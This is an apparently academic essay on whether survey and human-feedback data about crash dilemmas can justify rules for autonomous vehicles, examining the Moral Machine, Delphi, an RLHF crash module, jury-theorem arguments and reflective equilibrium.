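The general problem goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739 that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be done. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, apply Hume's point to the Moral Machine. For crash models, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The data record what people chose, or what they said they would choose.
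2. No set of facts about people's choices entails, by itself, what ought to be done.
3. So the data cannot show that a car ought to follow people's choices unless someone adds a moral premise.

A participant who answers "the car should brake" has made a moral claim and not just expressed a taste, so a defender of preference models might question premise 1. But the dataset records only that the participant made the claim, which can be a fact even if the claim is false. The recorded choice may not reveal much about the person's values either. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) points out that someone may choose an option out of deep conviction, on a whim, to conform, through misunderstanding or to influence what the AI does later, and the data would look the same.

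Spizzirri also claims that more behavioural data could never resolve this ambiguity, which seems too strong. Researchers could help separate convictions from whims by repeating a question a month later, measuring how long people take to answer or asking for their reasons. However, even a perfect record of people's convictions would only describe what those people believe.

Premise 2 has some trivial exceptions. "The car braked" entails "Either the car braked or it ought to have swerved", which contains the word "ought". But nobody could use that sentence to decide what a car should do. A useful argument from a survey to a car's behaviour needs an extra premise, for example:

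- Most people would have the car brake in its lane.
- A car ought to do what most people would have it do.
- So the car ought to brake in its lane.

This argument is valid, but its second line is a moral claim that the survey did not test. Researchers could also survey people on whether cars ought to follow the majority, but the result would be another fact about what people think. It would still need a moral premise to show what cars ought to do.

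The is-ought argument does not show that the majority is wrong or that surveys are irrelevant, and it applies just as much to principles that engineers write in advance. Crash statistics, for example, help the Munich planner estimate the chance of a serious injury, but they cannot establish how much equality matters compared with total risk. A designer who writes down a principle has stated a moral premise that others can dispute, whereas with a preference model the premise may be hidden in the decision to have the car maximise the score the model has learned. There are serious arguments for such premises, and a defender of preference models needs at least one.

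### Assuming a framework and fitting the numbers

One reply accepts the is-ought argument and uses survey data for a narrower purpose. The designer openly assumes a moral framework, such as "the car ought to minimise total harm, weighted by how bad people consider each kind of harm", and uses the data only to estimate the weights. The designer then doesn't need the data to show that anything is right, because the framework already specifies how to use them.

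Spizzirri answers that this reply "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". The example is assistance games, a family of AI designs that assume a person has a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and estimate that function from the person's behavior. Assuming that human values take this form is already a moral commitment, even if it looks like a technical decision.

Suppose that a car must hit either a child or an adult, and a survey finds that 60% of people would have it hit the adult. A designer who thinks the majority should decide will build a car that always hits the adult. One who thinks each view deserves its proportional share will build a car that hits the adult in 60% of such crashes. One who thinks nobody should be at greater risk because of their age will disregard the survey and perhaps build a car that brakes in its lane. All three designers accept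 the survey's result but build different cars because their ethical frameworks differ, and they cannot use the result to choose between those frameworks.

Spizzirri's answer is correct, but it is a weak objection to a designer who admits to assuming a framework. Every argument about what a car ought to do starts from some moral premise, and some premises are far less controversial than others. Almost everyone agrees that, other things being equal, a car should cause a bruise rather than a broken spine. A designer who starts from that premise can get useful numbers by asking people with experience of various injuries how bad they are. Moving the gap is an improvement if people can examine and mostly accept the new premise, but it is less helpful if the new premise is that a stranger's life has whatever value the average website visitor gives it.

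Spizzirri also draws a deeper objection from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If so, no correct weights exist, and a better survey could not find them. Spizzirri concludes that human values do not form a utility function, but Berlin's view, known as value pluralism, is contested. It would also be as much of a problem for weights that come from philosophers or engineers. A car that is about to crash must do something, so its behaviour will imply some trade-off whether or not a correct one exists. Pluralism does challenge the idea that a fitted weight of 1.5 is a discovery about the relative importance of two people.

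Weights can also go out of date. Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications of values that developers stop revising, and the weights in a fleet of cars could easily become one. Cars might still use weights from a survey taken in the previous decade, after views about cyclists or AVs had changed. Regular updates would keep the weights in line with public opinion, but they would not supply the missing moral premise.

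### Critics of the Moral Machine as a guide to design

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, accepts that what people say they prefer has no obvious bearing on what we should prefer, but thinks the Moral Machine has a deeper fault. Its users judge what one car should do in one crash, but an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy". Jaques thinks we should ask what kind of world a rule would create if every car followed it.

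Jaques tests several rules this way. If cars swerve towards elderly people to spare children, a supermarket car park becomes safe for children but so dangerous for older people that they lose access to public places. If cars mount the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, pedestrians will be safer walking in the road. A rule that spares only those who cross legally amounts to the death penalty for jaywalking. Jaques suggests looking for ways to keep the choice from arising, such as guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines, and perhaps leaving the remaining cases to chance.

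The car park example is exaggerated, because a car would use the rule only when it could not avoid a crash, and most trips through a car park would not involve one. For the same reason, the rule would probably have little effect on where pedestrians walk. But the objection about fairness does not depend on how often the rule is used. A rule that adds even a tiny risk to every older person's shopping trip because of their age needs a justification, and people can click through a series of individual crashes without giving one.

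Jaques also argues that the website's design encourages bias. A visitor who must choose between two strangers, knowing only that one is a doctor and the other is homeless, will base the choice on that difference. The categories are also poor guides to social value, since many homeless people are military veterans and a doctor may be a criminal. Bigman and Gray's experiments support part of this criticism, because most participants chose equal treatment when they had the option. However, Jaques goes too far in claiming that the Moral Machine guarantees wrong answers. It also recorded strong preferences for saving more people and for saving humans over animals, which are right according to many moral theories.

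Bigman and Gray asked about policies rather than single crashes, which shows that researchers can partly fix the fault Jaques considers most fundamental. Researchers could also describe the car park to participants and ask which rule should apply there. This would produce better evidence of what people think about policies, but it would not show which policy is right.

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes a four-step argument to the experiment's creators and argues that the experiment fails at every step. They find out what the public would prefer to happen, then claim that the public accepts cars that follow those preferences. They presume that this agreement gives moral licence, and they treat that licence as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle when those people's deaths would save the occupants.

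The step from popular acceptance to moral permission fails because of the is-ought argument, and it would fail even if the survey had measured public opinion perfectly. Consent can sometimes make an action permissible, as when a patient agrees to an operation. But a pedestrian hit by the car may never have seen the survey, and other people's agreement is not the pedestrian's consent. Harris' last step fits the data less well. Moral Machine visitors slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, so following their preferences would not generally mean sacrificing people outside the car for those inside.

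In the Oxford talk *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Hubert Etienne calls the whole approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation". Etienne also sees a danger to democracy in computational social choice, which studies how computers can combine people's preferences. According to LaCroix's *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Etienne objects that the Moral Machine and the voting proposal rely on social acceptability instead of fairness or rightness, and that individuals' opinions about dilemmas may change a great deal over time.

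Researchers can test whether opinions change by asking the same people again, but the concern about democracy is harder to answer with data. Talat and colleagues describe a similar system as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without letting anyone debate or contest the result. Unlike voters in an ordinary election, Moral Machine visitors did not know they were voting, did not hear opposing arguments and could not reverse the decision later. A simulated vote among models of these visitors would have the same problems.

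### Dilemmas as a test of ethical software

LaCroix's own objection concerns benchmarks, which use test questions to measure how well a system performs. A benchmark for recognising images works because each picture has a correct label, such as "cat". To build one from the Moral Machine, researchers would treat the most popular answer to each dilemma as the correct label and score a car's software by how often it agrees. LaCroix argues that this score would measure agreement with a group of people on average, and that researchers who call it ethical performance mistake a fact about society for a fact about morality.

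Philosophers also designed these dilemmas to study moral intuitions. Foot introduced the runaway tram in a discussion of abortion, and philosophers vary the details of such cases to find out which features change people's intuitions. LaCroix says the result is conditional: if you have these intuitions, this principle may explain why. On this view, using a dilemma to check whether software is ethical is a category mistake, because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

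The claim that moral dilemmas have no right answer is probably too strong. They are designed to be difficult, but a difficult question can still have a right answer, and many philosophers who discuss the footbridge case believe that pushing the person is wrong. The Moral Machine also includes easier choices, such as whether to save several people or several cats. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could validate software if everyone had already agreed on the correct moral theory. Even without that agreement, engineers can use dilemmas to test whether a car follows a particular theory, as long as they don't present a high score as proof that the theory is correct.

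People who think that no objective moral facts exist can also reply that surveys are the closest available measure of ethical behaviour, because there is nothing for people's judgements to be right or wrong about. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers often present survey results as if they measured moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni add that a moral benchmark needs objective moral facts to compare software with, and that philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. A researcher who denies that moral facts exist therefore cannot claim that a high score shows that a car's choices match them.

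LaCroix worries that an accepted benchmark would let companies call a car ethical because it scores well on trolley problems. Researchers still build tests of this kind. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has 90 dilemmas in six categories, including 15 trolley cases and 15 medical ones, and scores the answers with a "morality metric". It is also meant to show whether a model applies moral rules consistently to dilemmas that share a structure but differ in presentation. LaCroix's objection does not apply to this second use, because a model that gives opposite answers to two equivalent dilemmas has made a mistake even if nobody knows which answer is right.

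### What the creators claimed

According to LaCroix, Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's creators, has said that its original purpose was purely descriptive. Prospect's *driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* reports that the aim was to find common priorities, not the majority's view on every possible scenario. Awad and colleagues argued that society's expectations about how to divide risk on the road would have to be measured. Measuring them is reasonable, because even a regulator who plans to overrule public opinion needs to know what it is.

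This reply works for the experiment but not for everything its creators did with the data. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan also helped write the proposal for a voting system. In it, they say that the data can be used to automate decisions even without agreed moral principles. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page lists the proposal among the Moral Machine project's papers, and LaCroix regards it as the point where the project moves from describing opinions to recommending actions.

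A version of the voting proposal appeared in 2017, before the experiment's results were published, although LaCroix treats the proposal as a later step, published a month after the results. At least some of the experiment's creators therefore had a normative use in mind early on. They supply a moral premise, that society's choice should stand in for the principles on which philosophers cannot agree, so they did not make a simple logical error. But the premise is weak as it stands, because disagreement among philosophers shows that their principles are uncertain, not that majority opinion is any more reliable.

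### When a prediction becomes a verdict

A dispute about the language model Delphi raises the question of whether a system can avoid the problem by claiming only to describe opinions. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi answers that "helping a friend" is good, but that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. Its judgements matched people's for 92.8% of examples it had not seen before.

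Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive and compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions from many countries without endorsing them. They write that treating the most common opinions as binding "requires additional arguments", which they do not provide. They accept the is-ought argument but deny that it applies to Delphi. Talat and colleagues reply that any system issuing moral judgements is normative, whatever its developers call it, because such judgements are claims about what ought to be.

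Jiang and colleagues' own definitions support the critics. They give "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive claim and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a prescriptive one, and Delphi's answers take the prescriptive form. Developers could fix this by having the system answer "Most of our annotators would call this bad", which is descriptive, like an opinion poll result. They would also have to specify who the annotators were. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard moral questionnaires and found that its answers tended to reflect the views of the groups its annotators came from. Delphi rejected every statement that justified harming someone for a greater good.

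This defence does not apply to a car's planner. Delphi's users can read its answer, disagree and do something else, but a pedestrian has no chance to reject the planner's output before the car acts on it. A preference model may be purely descriptive in research, but a company that uses it to steer a car has decided that the car should act on its predictions. The company needs to defend that decision even if the model's developers never recommended it.

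### The Ethical Decision Head

A car's training on human judgements can be hard to interpret. One example is the crash module that Mbrice and colleagues call the Ethical Decision Head. It uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to maximise a score learned from people's comparisons of behaviour. The researchers wrote 200 emergency scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

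A written codebook gave every emergency a correct answer under each of two rules. Under the "utilitarian" rule, the correct answer was whichever of the module's three manoeuvres would hit the fewest pedestrians. This meant swerving left in 100 emergencies, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Under the "Kantian" rule, the correct answer was always to keep course, which the researchers treat as a duty never to use a person as a means to an end. Many Kantians would dispute this version of their theory. A car that swerves to avoid five people and hits a sixth does not use the sixth person to save the others, because swerving would have saved them even if the sixth person had not been there.

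The human feedback came from two people at a college who had never studied these moral theories. They chose the trajectory they considered more ethical in each pair. A reward model learned a score for each action from these choices, using the same formula as Gros and colleagues' preference model. The researchers then trained the policy, the part that chooses the manoeuvre, over two million simulated steps. The learned score made up 70% of the policy's reward, and fixed safety rules made up the rest.

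The Kantian version learned to keep its course every time. The researchers present this only as a check that the training was stable, because a program that ignored the emergency would get the same result. The utilitarian version matched the casualty rule in 17 of 40 tests (42.5%). When the researchers replaced the human feedback with a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

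These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 42.5% is a test result and the 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. The 90.3% can't be a share of the 40 test emergencies, since 36 correct answers would be 90.0% and 37 would be 92.5%. The test was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 42.5% runs from about 29% to 58%. Even so, human feedback probably lowered agreement with the casualty rule by a lot. A car that always swerved left would have matched the rule in half of the 200 emergencies.

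### Self-sacrifice or a failure of training

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the policy faithfully learned what the raters valued. They say that in about half of the emergencies it departed from the casualty rule in favour of self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded. They also see signs of omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. On this reading, RLHF taught the car ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

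In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, most people approved of a car that sacrificed its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and many people refuse to push someone off the footbridge even to save five. Two raters could easily have held views like these, and a reward model could have learned them.

Alternatively, the training may have failed. The policy never chose to swerve left, although this was the correct answer more often than any other. A policy that never swerves left cannot match the rule in more than 50% of the emergencies, and accuracy levelled off near that limit during training. The paper's text says that the result is "not an artifact of model failure", but one graph's caption says that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences, meaning that it learned accidental details of the training data that do not hold in new cases. In the graph, the learned score stops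 improving while performance on the casualty rule continues to fall.

The pattern of errors fits a training failure better than a preference for self-sacrifice. If left was the correct answer in about half of the 40 tests, as in the full set, then the policy got about 17 of the other 20 right. It seems to have followed the casualty rule fairly well except when the rule required a left turn. A preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously rule out only one direction, unless swerving left happened to differ in some other way in these scenarios. The policy supposedly chose self-sacrifice in "half of the emergencies", which is also about how often left was correct, so these may be the same finding.

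The definition of the casualty rule makes the self-sacrifice reading even harder to accept. The rule counts only pedestrians, so a policy that sacrificed passengers to save pedestrians would agree with it. To depart from the rule, the policy had to hit more pedestrians than necessary, and it is difficult to see why raters would admire that as heroism. Omission bias could explain why raters preferred to keep going straight, but not why the policy would still swerve right.

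Removing the human feedback did not show why the policy never swerved left, because it removed both the raters' opinions and the reward model. The Kantian check does not help either, since a policy can pass it without learning to tell left from right. A better test would keep the reward model but replace the two raters with a program that always prefers the trajectory with fewer casualties. If the policy still never swerved left, the training would be at fault, but if it did, the raters' preferences would be the likelier cause. The researchers could also mirror every scenario and count how often the raters preferred a left turn.

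For now, a training failure is the better explanation, although the raters may also have valued self-sacrifice. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general and may have had idiosyncratic preferences. The team also did not keep statistics on how consistently the graders applied the codebook.

### Accurate by whose standard

Suppose that the more flattering reading is correct and the policy learned the raters' values perfectly. The 42.5% would then be a measure of how often two people agreed with a rule about casualties. Scoring the same policy against the raters' own choices would give 100%. Invented results for two cars, in ten emergencies where the raters and the casualty rule agree on six, show how the choice of standard can reverse a ranking:

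| Car | Matches the casualty rule | Matches the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the casualty rule | 100% | 60% |
| Follows the raters | 60% | 100% |

Each car is perfect by one standard and mediocre by the other. Testing more emergencies would make all four percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which standard matters. Calling the codebook's answers "ground truth", as the researchers do, doesn't show this either, because the answers are true only in the sense that they follow from a rule somebody chose. That rule ignores passengers, so some of the same manoeuvres could have counted as wrong under a different utilitarian codebook.

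Mbrice and colleagues ask whether human feedback is an appropriate way to make a machine follow a particular moral theory. It surely isn't if the theory is their casualty rule, because the module already receives the number of pedestrians in each direction. A few lines of code could pick the smallest number and match the rule every time, apart from ties. Human feedback is worth collecting only if people notice something the rule leaves out, such as the passengers or the difference between a bruise and a death. A policy that improved on the rule in this way would sometimes have to disagree with it, which would lower the policy's accuracy score.

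## Three arguments from people's choices to a rule for vehicles

Survey data cannot show what a car ought to do without a moral premise, and defenders of preference models have offered several. Some argue that a rule the public would choose is fair to impose even if it is mistaken. Others argue that the combined judgements of many people are good evidence of what is right. The most cautious would start with people's choices, then test them against moral principles and revise them before any car acts on them.

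### Whether a public choice is fair to impose

The argument from legitimacy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A fleet needs some rule for crashes, whether or not anyone knows which rule is right.
2. Informed people, including experts, reasonably disagree about which rule is right.
3. When people reasonably disagree, it is fair to impose the rule that the public would choose.
4. A preference model fitted to enough people shows which rule the public would choose.
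5. So it is fair to impose the model's rule.

This argument can hold even if the majority is wrong. A town might vote for a speed limit of 30 km/h when 40 would have been better. Residents who voted for 40 can think the decision mistaken and still accept that the town had the right to make it. Noothigattu and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their voting proposal.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, accept part of this argument. They write that in a democracy, a policy's match with public preferences is a reason in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. They add that leaving the decision to philosophers would not avoid the problem, because moral theories also rest on intuitions, and those of a few philosophers may be unusual. In a more modest version of the argument, policymakers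 make the decision but use public preferences to break ties. If they overrule the public, they at least know what resistance to expect and what they have to justify.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because Moral Machine visitors were disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues think the size of the dataset eases this worry, since many thousands of people from other groups also took part. But those people were self-selected too. A better reply is that Bigman and Gray got similar results with more representative samples.

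The website is harder to defend as a vote, because its visitors did not know they were choosing a policy. A referendum would fix this but produce a very rough answer. If 60% of voters agreed that cars should favour children, an engineer still wouldn't know whether one child should count for as much as two adults, or ten. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often fail to capture the reasoning behind people's preferences.

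Someone must also decide whose preferences to count. Savulescu and colleagues point out that in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing people who obey the law. In the Southern cluster, the preference for sparing people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for sparing the young. A regulator who wants to use only the strongest preferences will get a different list depending on whether the relevant public is a country, a region or the world. No survey can settle which of these publics is the right one to use.

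Savulescu and colleagues also reject letting each owner choose the settings, because this would recreate the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found. Pedestrians would have no say in those settings.

A more basic objection to the third premise is that the public might choose a rule that wrongs somebody. The Moral Machine did not ask visitors whether they would save members of their own ethnic group first. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. They conclude that policymakers should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group, however strong.

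A defender can answer by limiting the premise to rules that respect everyone's basic claims, such as the claim not to be targeted because of one's ethnicity. This is a good answer, but the vote can't also determine what those claims are. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, makes a related point against Himmelreich, who thinks a rule for AVs needs broad social acceptance. Keeling agrees, but replies that acceptance may not be sufficient. If people's preferences alone determined the rule, nobody could object on moral grounds to an immoral rule that people preferred. Keeling also doubts that moral arguments and public acceptance must conflict, since laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and almost everyone accepts them.

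Noothigattu and colleagues propose that engineers add ethical and legal principles to the system over time, with the car falling back on society's choice whenever the principles do not settle a case. The car would therefore always have an answer. However, the fallback would operate from the first day, and the Moral Machine version includes gender and profession, so the car would weigh gender until somebody added a principle against it. It would be safer to set the limits first and let the public choose only among the rules that remain.

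### Whether many judgements are better than one

Some critics have worried that a machine that learns morality from people could never be morally better than people. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, reply that combining many people's views might produce a better system than any individual, because one person's peculiar mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". This is an argument about truth, so it needs different premises from the argument about legitimacy:

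1. A crash dilemma has a right answer.
2. Each person is more likely than not to judge it correctly.
3. People make their mistakes independently of each other.
4. So the majority of a large group is very likely to be right.

The mathematics behind it is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people judge a dilemma with two options, and each has a probability p of choosing the right one. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

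P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k people are right. If p is 60%, about 61 people will be right on average. That number typically varies by about 5, so it rarely falls below 51, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If p is 45%, only about 45 people are right on average, and the majority is right about 16% of the time.

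| Chance that each person is right | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Adding people to a group therefore makes its majority more likely to be right if each person is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. Noothigattu and colleagues' data include 1.3 million Moral Machine users. With that many independent judges, a majority would be right about 99% of the time if each person were right 50.1% of the time, but only about 1% of the time if each were right 49.9% of the time. The size of the dataset is therefore a reason to trust the majority only if people judge these dilemmas better than chance.

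Nobody knows the right answers to hard cases, so researchers can't remove this doubt by checking people's judgements against them. They can check judgements on easy cases, such as whether to hit a person or an empty parked car, but doing well on these doesn't show that people do well on hard ones. They can also test for consistency. If 30% of people change their answer when a researcher rewords a dilemma, each of them must be wrong about one of the two versions, so average accuracy can be no higher than 85% even if everyone else is always right. This test can reveal that people are unreliable, but passing it would not prove that they are better than chance.

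### Errors that people share

The third premise is a bigger problem. Suppose people are right 70% of the time in three quarters of dilemmas, but only 30% of the time in the other quarter, where a common prejudice misleads them. Each person is right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 people will almost always be right about the first kind of dilemma and almost always wrong about the second, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more people would not raise this figure.

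A weaker bias would do less harm. If the prejudice reduced people's accuracy in those dilemmas to 55%, the majority would still be right in about 84% of them. So the argument can still hold when people share some influences, as long as most people's judgements remain better than chance in each kind of case.

Several experiments have found influences that could affect many people's answers at once. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) ran seven studies on how people's perspective and way of making decisions affect their choices. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* compares the choices people make from the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and finds that perspective strongly determines what they want the car to do. A carmaker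 that surveys only its customers could therefore collect thousands of answers that all lean towards the passenger.

The law may be another shared influence. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), the legal scholar Bert Huang describes a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and is then heading for two cyclists. It can spare them only by crashing and sacrificing its passenger. Huang found evidence that the law can influence people's moral intuitions about the car's choice. People may reasonably count an action's illegality as one reason against it, so this influence need not be a mistake. But if a regulator uses a survey to decide what the law should be, the answers may partly reflect the existing law.

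Conitzer and colleagues discuss framing effects, where two descriptions of the same dilemma consistently produce different answers. They note that an AI system has to reproduce these effects if it is meant to predict people's judgements, but may have to avoid them if it is meant to judge coherently. A model that becomes better at predicting people could therefore be a worse moral guide, because it has learned their shared errors.

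The natural reply is to correct the errors. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) discusses ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, and proposes a multi-step method that combines written principles with learning from people. Its test case is deciding who receives a donated kidney. Ignorance is the easiest of the three to correct, because researchers can give people the facts and ask again. To correct a bias, researchers must first decide which influences count as biases, which is sometimes a moral question. For example, an engineer who removes the effect of gender from the data but keeps the effect of age is already using a principle about which differences matter.

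### Choices as a starting point

The argument from reflection makes this use of principles explicit:

1. A moral judgement that survives a careful search for bias is some reason to believe what it says.
2. The reason is stronger if several plausible moral theories support the same judgement.
3. When judgements and principles conflict, people should revise whichever has less support.
4. So a car ought to follow the rule that best fits both, once people have revised them.

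Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium and normally use it to describe how one person can reach justified moral beliefs. Rawls described an early version in 1951. Savulescu and colleagues adapt it to public policy, using survey data in place of one person's judgements.

The researchers first screen the data. The results should not depend on the order of the questions, irrelevant wording or people's moods, and the sample should represent the population. Participants should understand the dilemma and have time to think. The researchers would also correct people's stated choices with evidence of what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy.

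For crashes, this last correction could make the data worse, because a driver's behaviour in the final second before an impact comes partly from panic and habit.

In the next step, Savulescu and colleagues compare the remaining preferences with three moral theories. Under utilitarianism, people should maximise total well-being. Under their simplified version of contractualism, the right choice is the one people would make if they did not know who in the crash they would be. The Kantian approach forbids sacrificing one person's rights for the good of others, and in its strict form treats everyone equally whatever the numbers.

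| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Strict Kantian equality | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Against | Needs more evidence and deliberation |

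This approach filters preferences in a way the other two arguments cannot. It rejects the preference for women despite its popularity, and gives a reason for doing so. It also lets people challenge the result, for example by showing that most people underestimate how satisfied disabled people are with their lives.

The comparison is less rigorous than it looks in the table, because a theory is not much of a check on popular opinion if it can be rejected for being unpopular. Savulescu and colleagues set aside strict Kantian equality, which opposes saving the greater number, partly because almost nobody accepts it. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing care for newborn babies, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives instead of one, and the other two would have tossed a coin.

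Utilitarianism and contractualism are not independent either. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people who don't know their own place in a dilemma often choose as utilitarians would. If the two theories nearly always agree, the second adds little support beyond what the first provides.

Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no ready way to handle a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. Preferences about age are of this kind. In the lifeboat survey, participants favoured the infant who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss when it was as small as 40 years against 41. This suggests a possible compromise, in which a car could treat a child and an 80-year-old differently but ignore smaller age gaps. However, someone who thinks age should never count will not see this as a compromise, and the method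 does not show that they are wrong.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

One way to improve people's judgements before using them is to ask people to reason behind Rawls' veil of ignorance. Huang, Greene and Bazerman tested this in seven experiments with over 6,000 people (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, 2019). Participants first considered a dilemma as if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, and then said what ought to happen.

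Bonnefon and colleagues describe a case with one passenger and ten pedestrians. If you are equally likely to be any of the 11 people, your chance of surviving is 10 in 11 (91%) if the car sacrifices its passenger and 1 in 11 (9%) if it protects the passenger. Even a completely selfish person would therefore choose the sacrifice.

Huang and colleagues found that people who reasoned behind a veil of ignorance made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy decision about AVs and a donation of real money to charity. The experiments ruled out several other explanations, including anchoring on a number and simply taking other people's perspectives. This is good evidence that impartial reasoning changes what people choose. It supports a rule for cars only when combined with the plausible moral premise that choices made behind the veil are morally better.

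Martin and colleagues object that these experiments relied on self-interest and gave people uneven odds. They prefer to give each participant a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. Participants then have a 50% chance of survival whatever the car does, so self-interest gives them no reason to prefer either action. Participants who still want the car to save the ten pedestrians must have some other reason.

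Their design is better for measuring people's concern for others, but not obviously a fairer way to choose a rule. A 50% chance of each role gives one passenger as much weight as ten pedestrians together, while an equal chance of being each person gives all 11 the same weight. An engineer using the veil must choose between these, and the choice could change the result.

In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno and colleagues (2023) tested versions of the veil based on Rawls and on Harsanyi with AV dilemmas. The veil affected people's moral reasoning, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received information. Savulescu and colleagues want to screen out order effects, among other biases, so a researcher would need to vary the order before trusting the result.

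People's judgments about age can depend heavily on the method used to elicit them. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people how hospitals should allocate scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, reasoning behind the veil moved people towards saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition to doing so. Yet about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted AVs to treat children and elderly people equally when they had that option.

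Both methods try to make people impartial. Behind the veil, people ask which policy would be best for them on average, and a younger patient usually has more years to gain. When equal treatment is an option, people ask whether the car should take age into account at all. People who agree that a rule should be impartial can still disagree about which question captures impartiality.

### Using dilemmas to test principles

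Keeling gives dilemmas a smaller role than the voting proposal does. They can show that a proposed principle is false, but they can't settle how a car should act. Keeling compares dilemmas to the ideal gas law, which describes gases whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still helps predict how real gases behave.

De Freitas and colleagues write that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling takes this to imply that harm is the only thing that matters, and tests that claim with a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an AV brakes, the motorcyclist hits and kills the pedestrians. If it accelerates, it hits and kills the motorcyclist but saves the crowd. If only harm mattered, the AV would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something else must matter too, such as the difference between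 doing harm and allowing it.

This is a little unfair to De Freitas and colleagues, because a main goal need not be the only one. But it is a good test of the casualty rule that Mbrice and colleagues used as their standard, which also counts only the number of pedestrians hit. In the earlier example of a pedestrian and a cyclist, a planner could include the distinction between doing and allowing harm by multiplying the cyclist's harm by 1.5.

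Keeling also answers the objection that real crashes involve risk while trolley cases involve certainty. A planner that minimises expected harm multiplies the probability of each outcome by a value, and it needs that value whether the probability is 1% or 100%. Dilemmas help to identify what should go into the value. This seems right, although dilemmas can't show how much each consideration should count. The motorcyclist case suggests that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but it doesn't show whether the weight on doing harm should be 1.5 or 5.

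A committed utilitarian could keep the principle and reject the intuition, perhaps as a case of omission bias. A survey would help by showing whether people in many countries share Keeling's intuition and whether it survives a change of wording. Knowing people's reasons would also help. In *All things equal*, an interview study of AV experts, 17 participants appealed to saving more lives when explaining their views on trolley problems. Some of them also gave the practical reason that a group's movements are harder for a car to predict than one person's. A preference model would record the same choice for either reason, though the practical reason would disappear if prediction improved.

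### Who revises the rule, and when

Reflection can continue indefinitely, because a person can always find another case that conflicts with a principle, and the millions of people in a society start from different views. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, asks whether the method is for individuals or the public. Savulescu and colleagues propose that, where possible, small groups of citizens first discuss the survey results in a citizens' jury or assembly. Policymakers would then decide, with advice from ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public.

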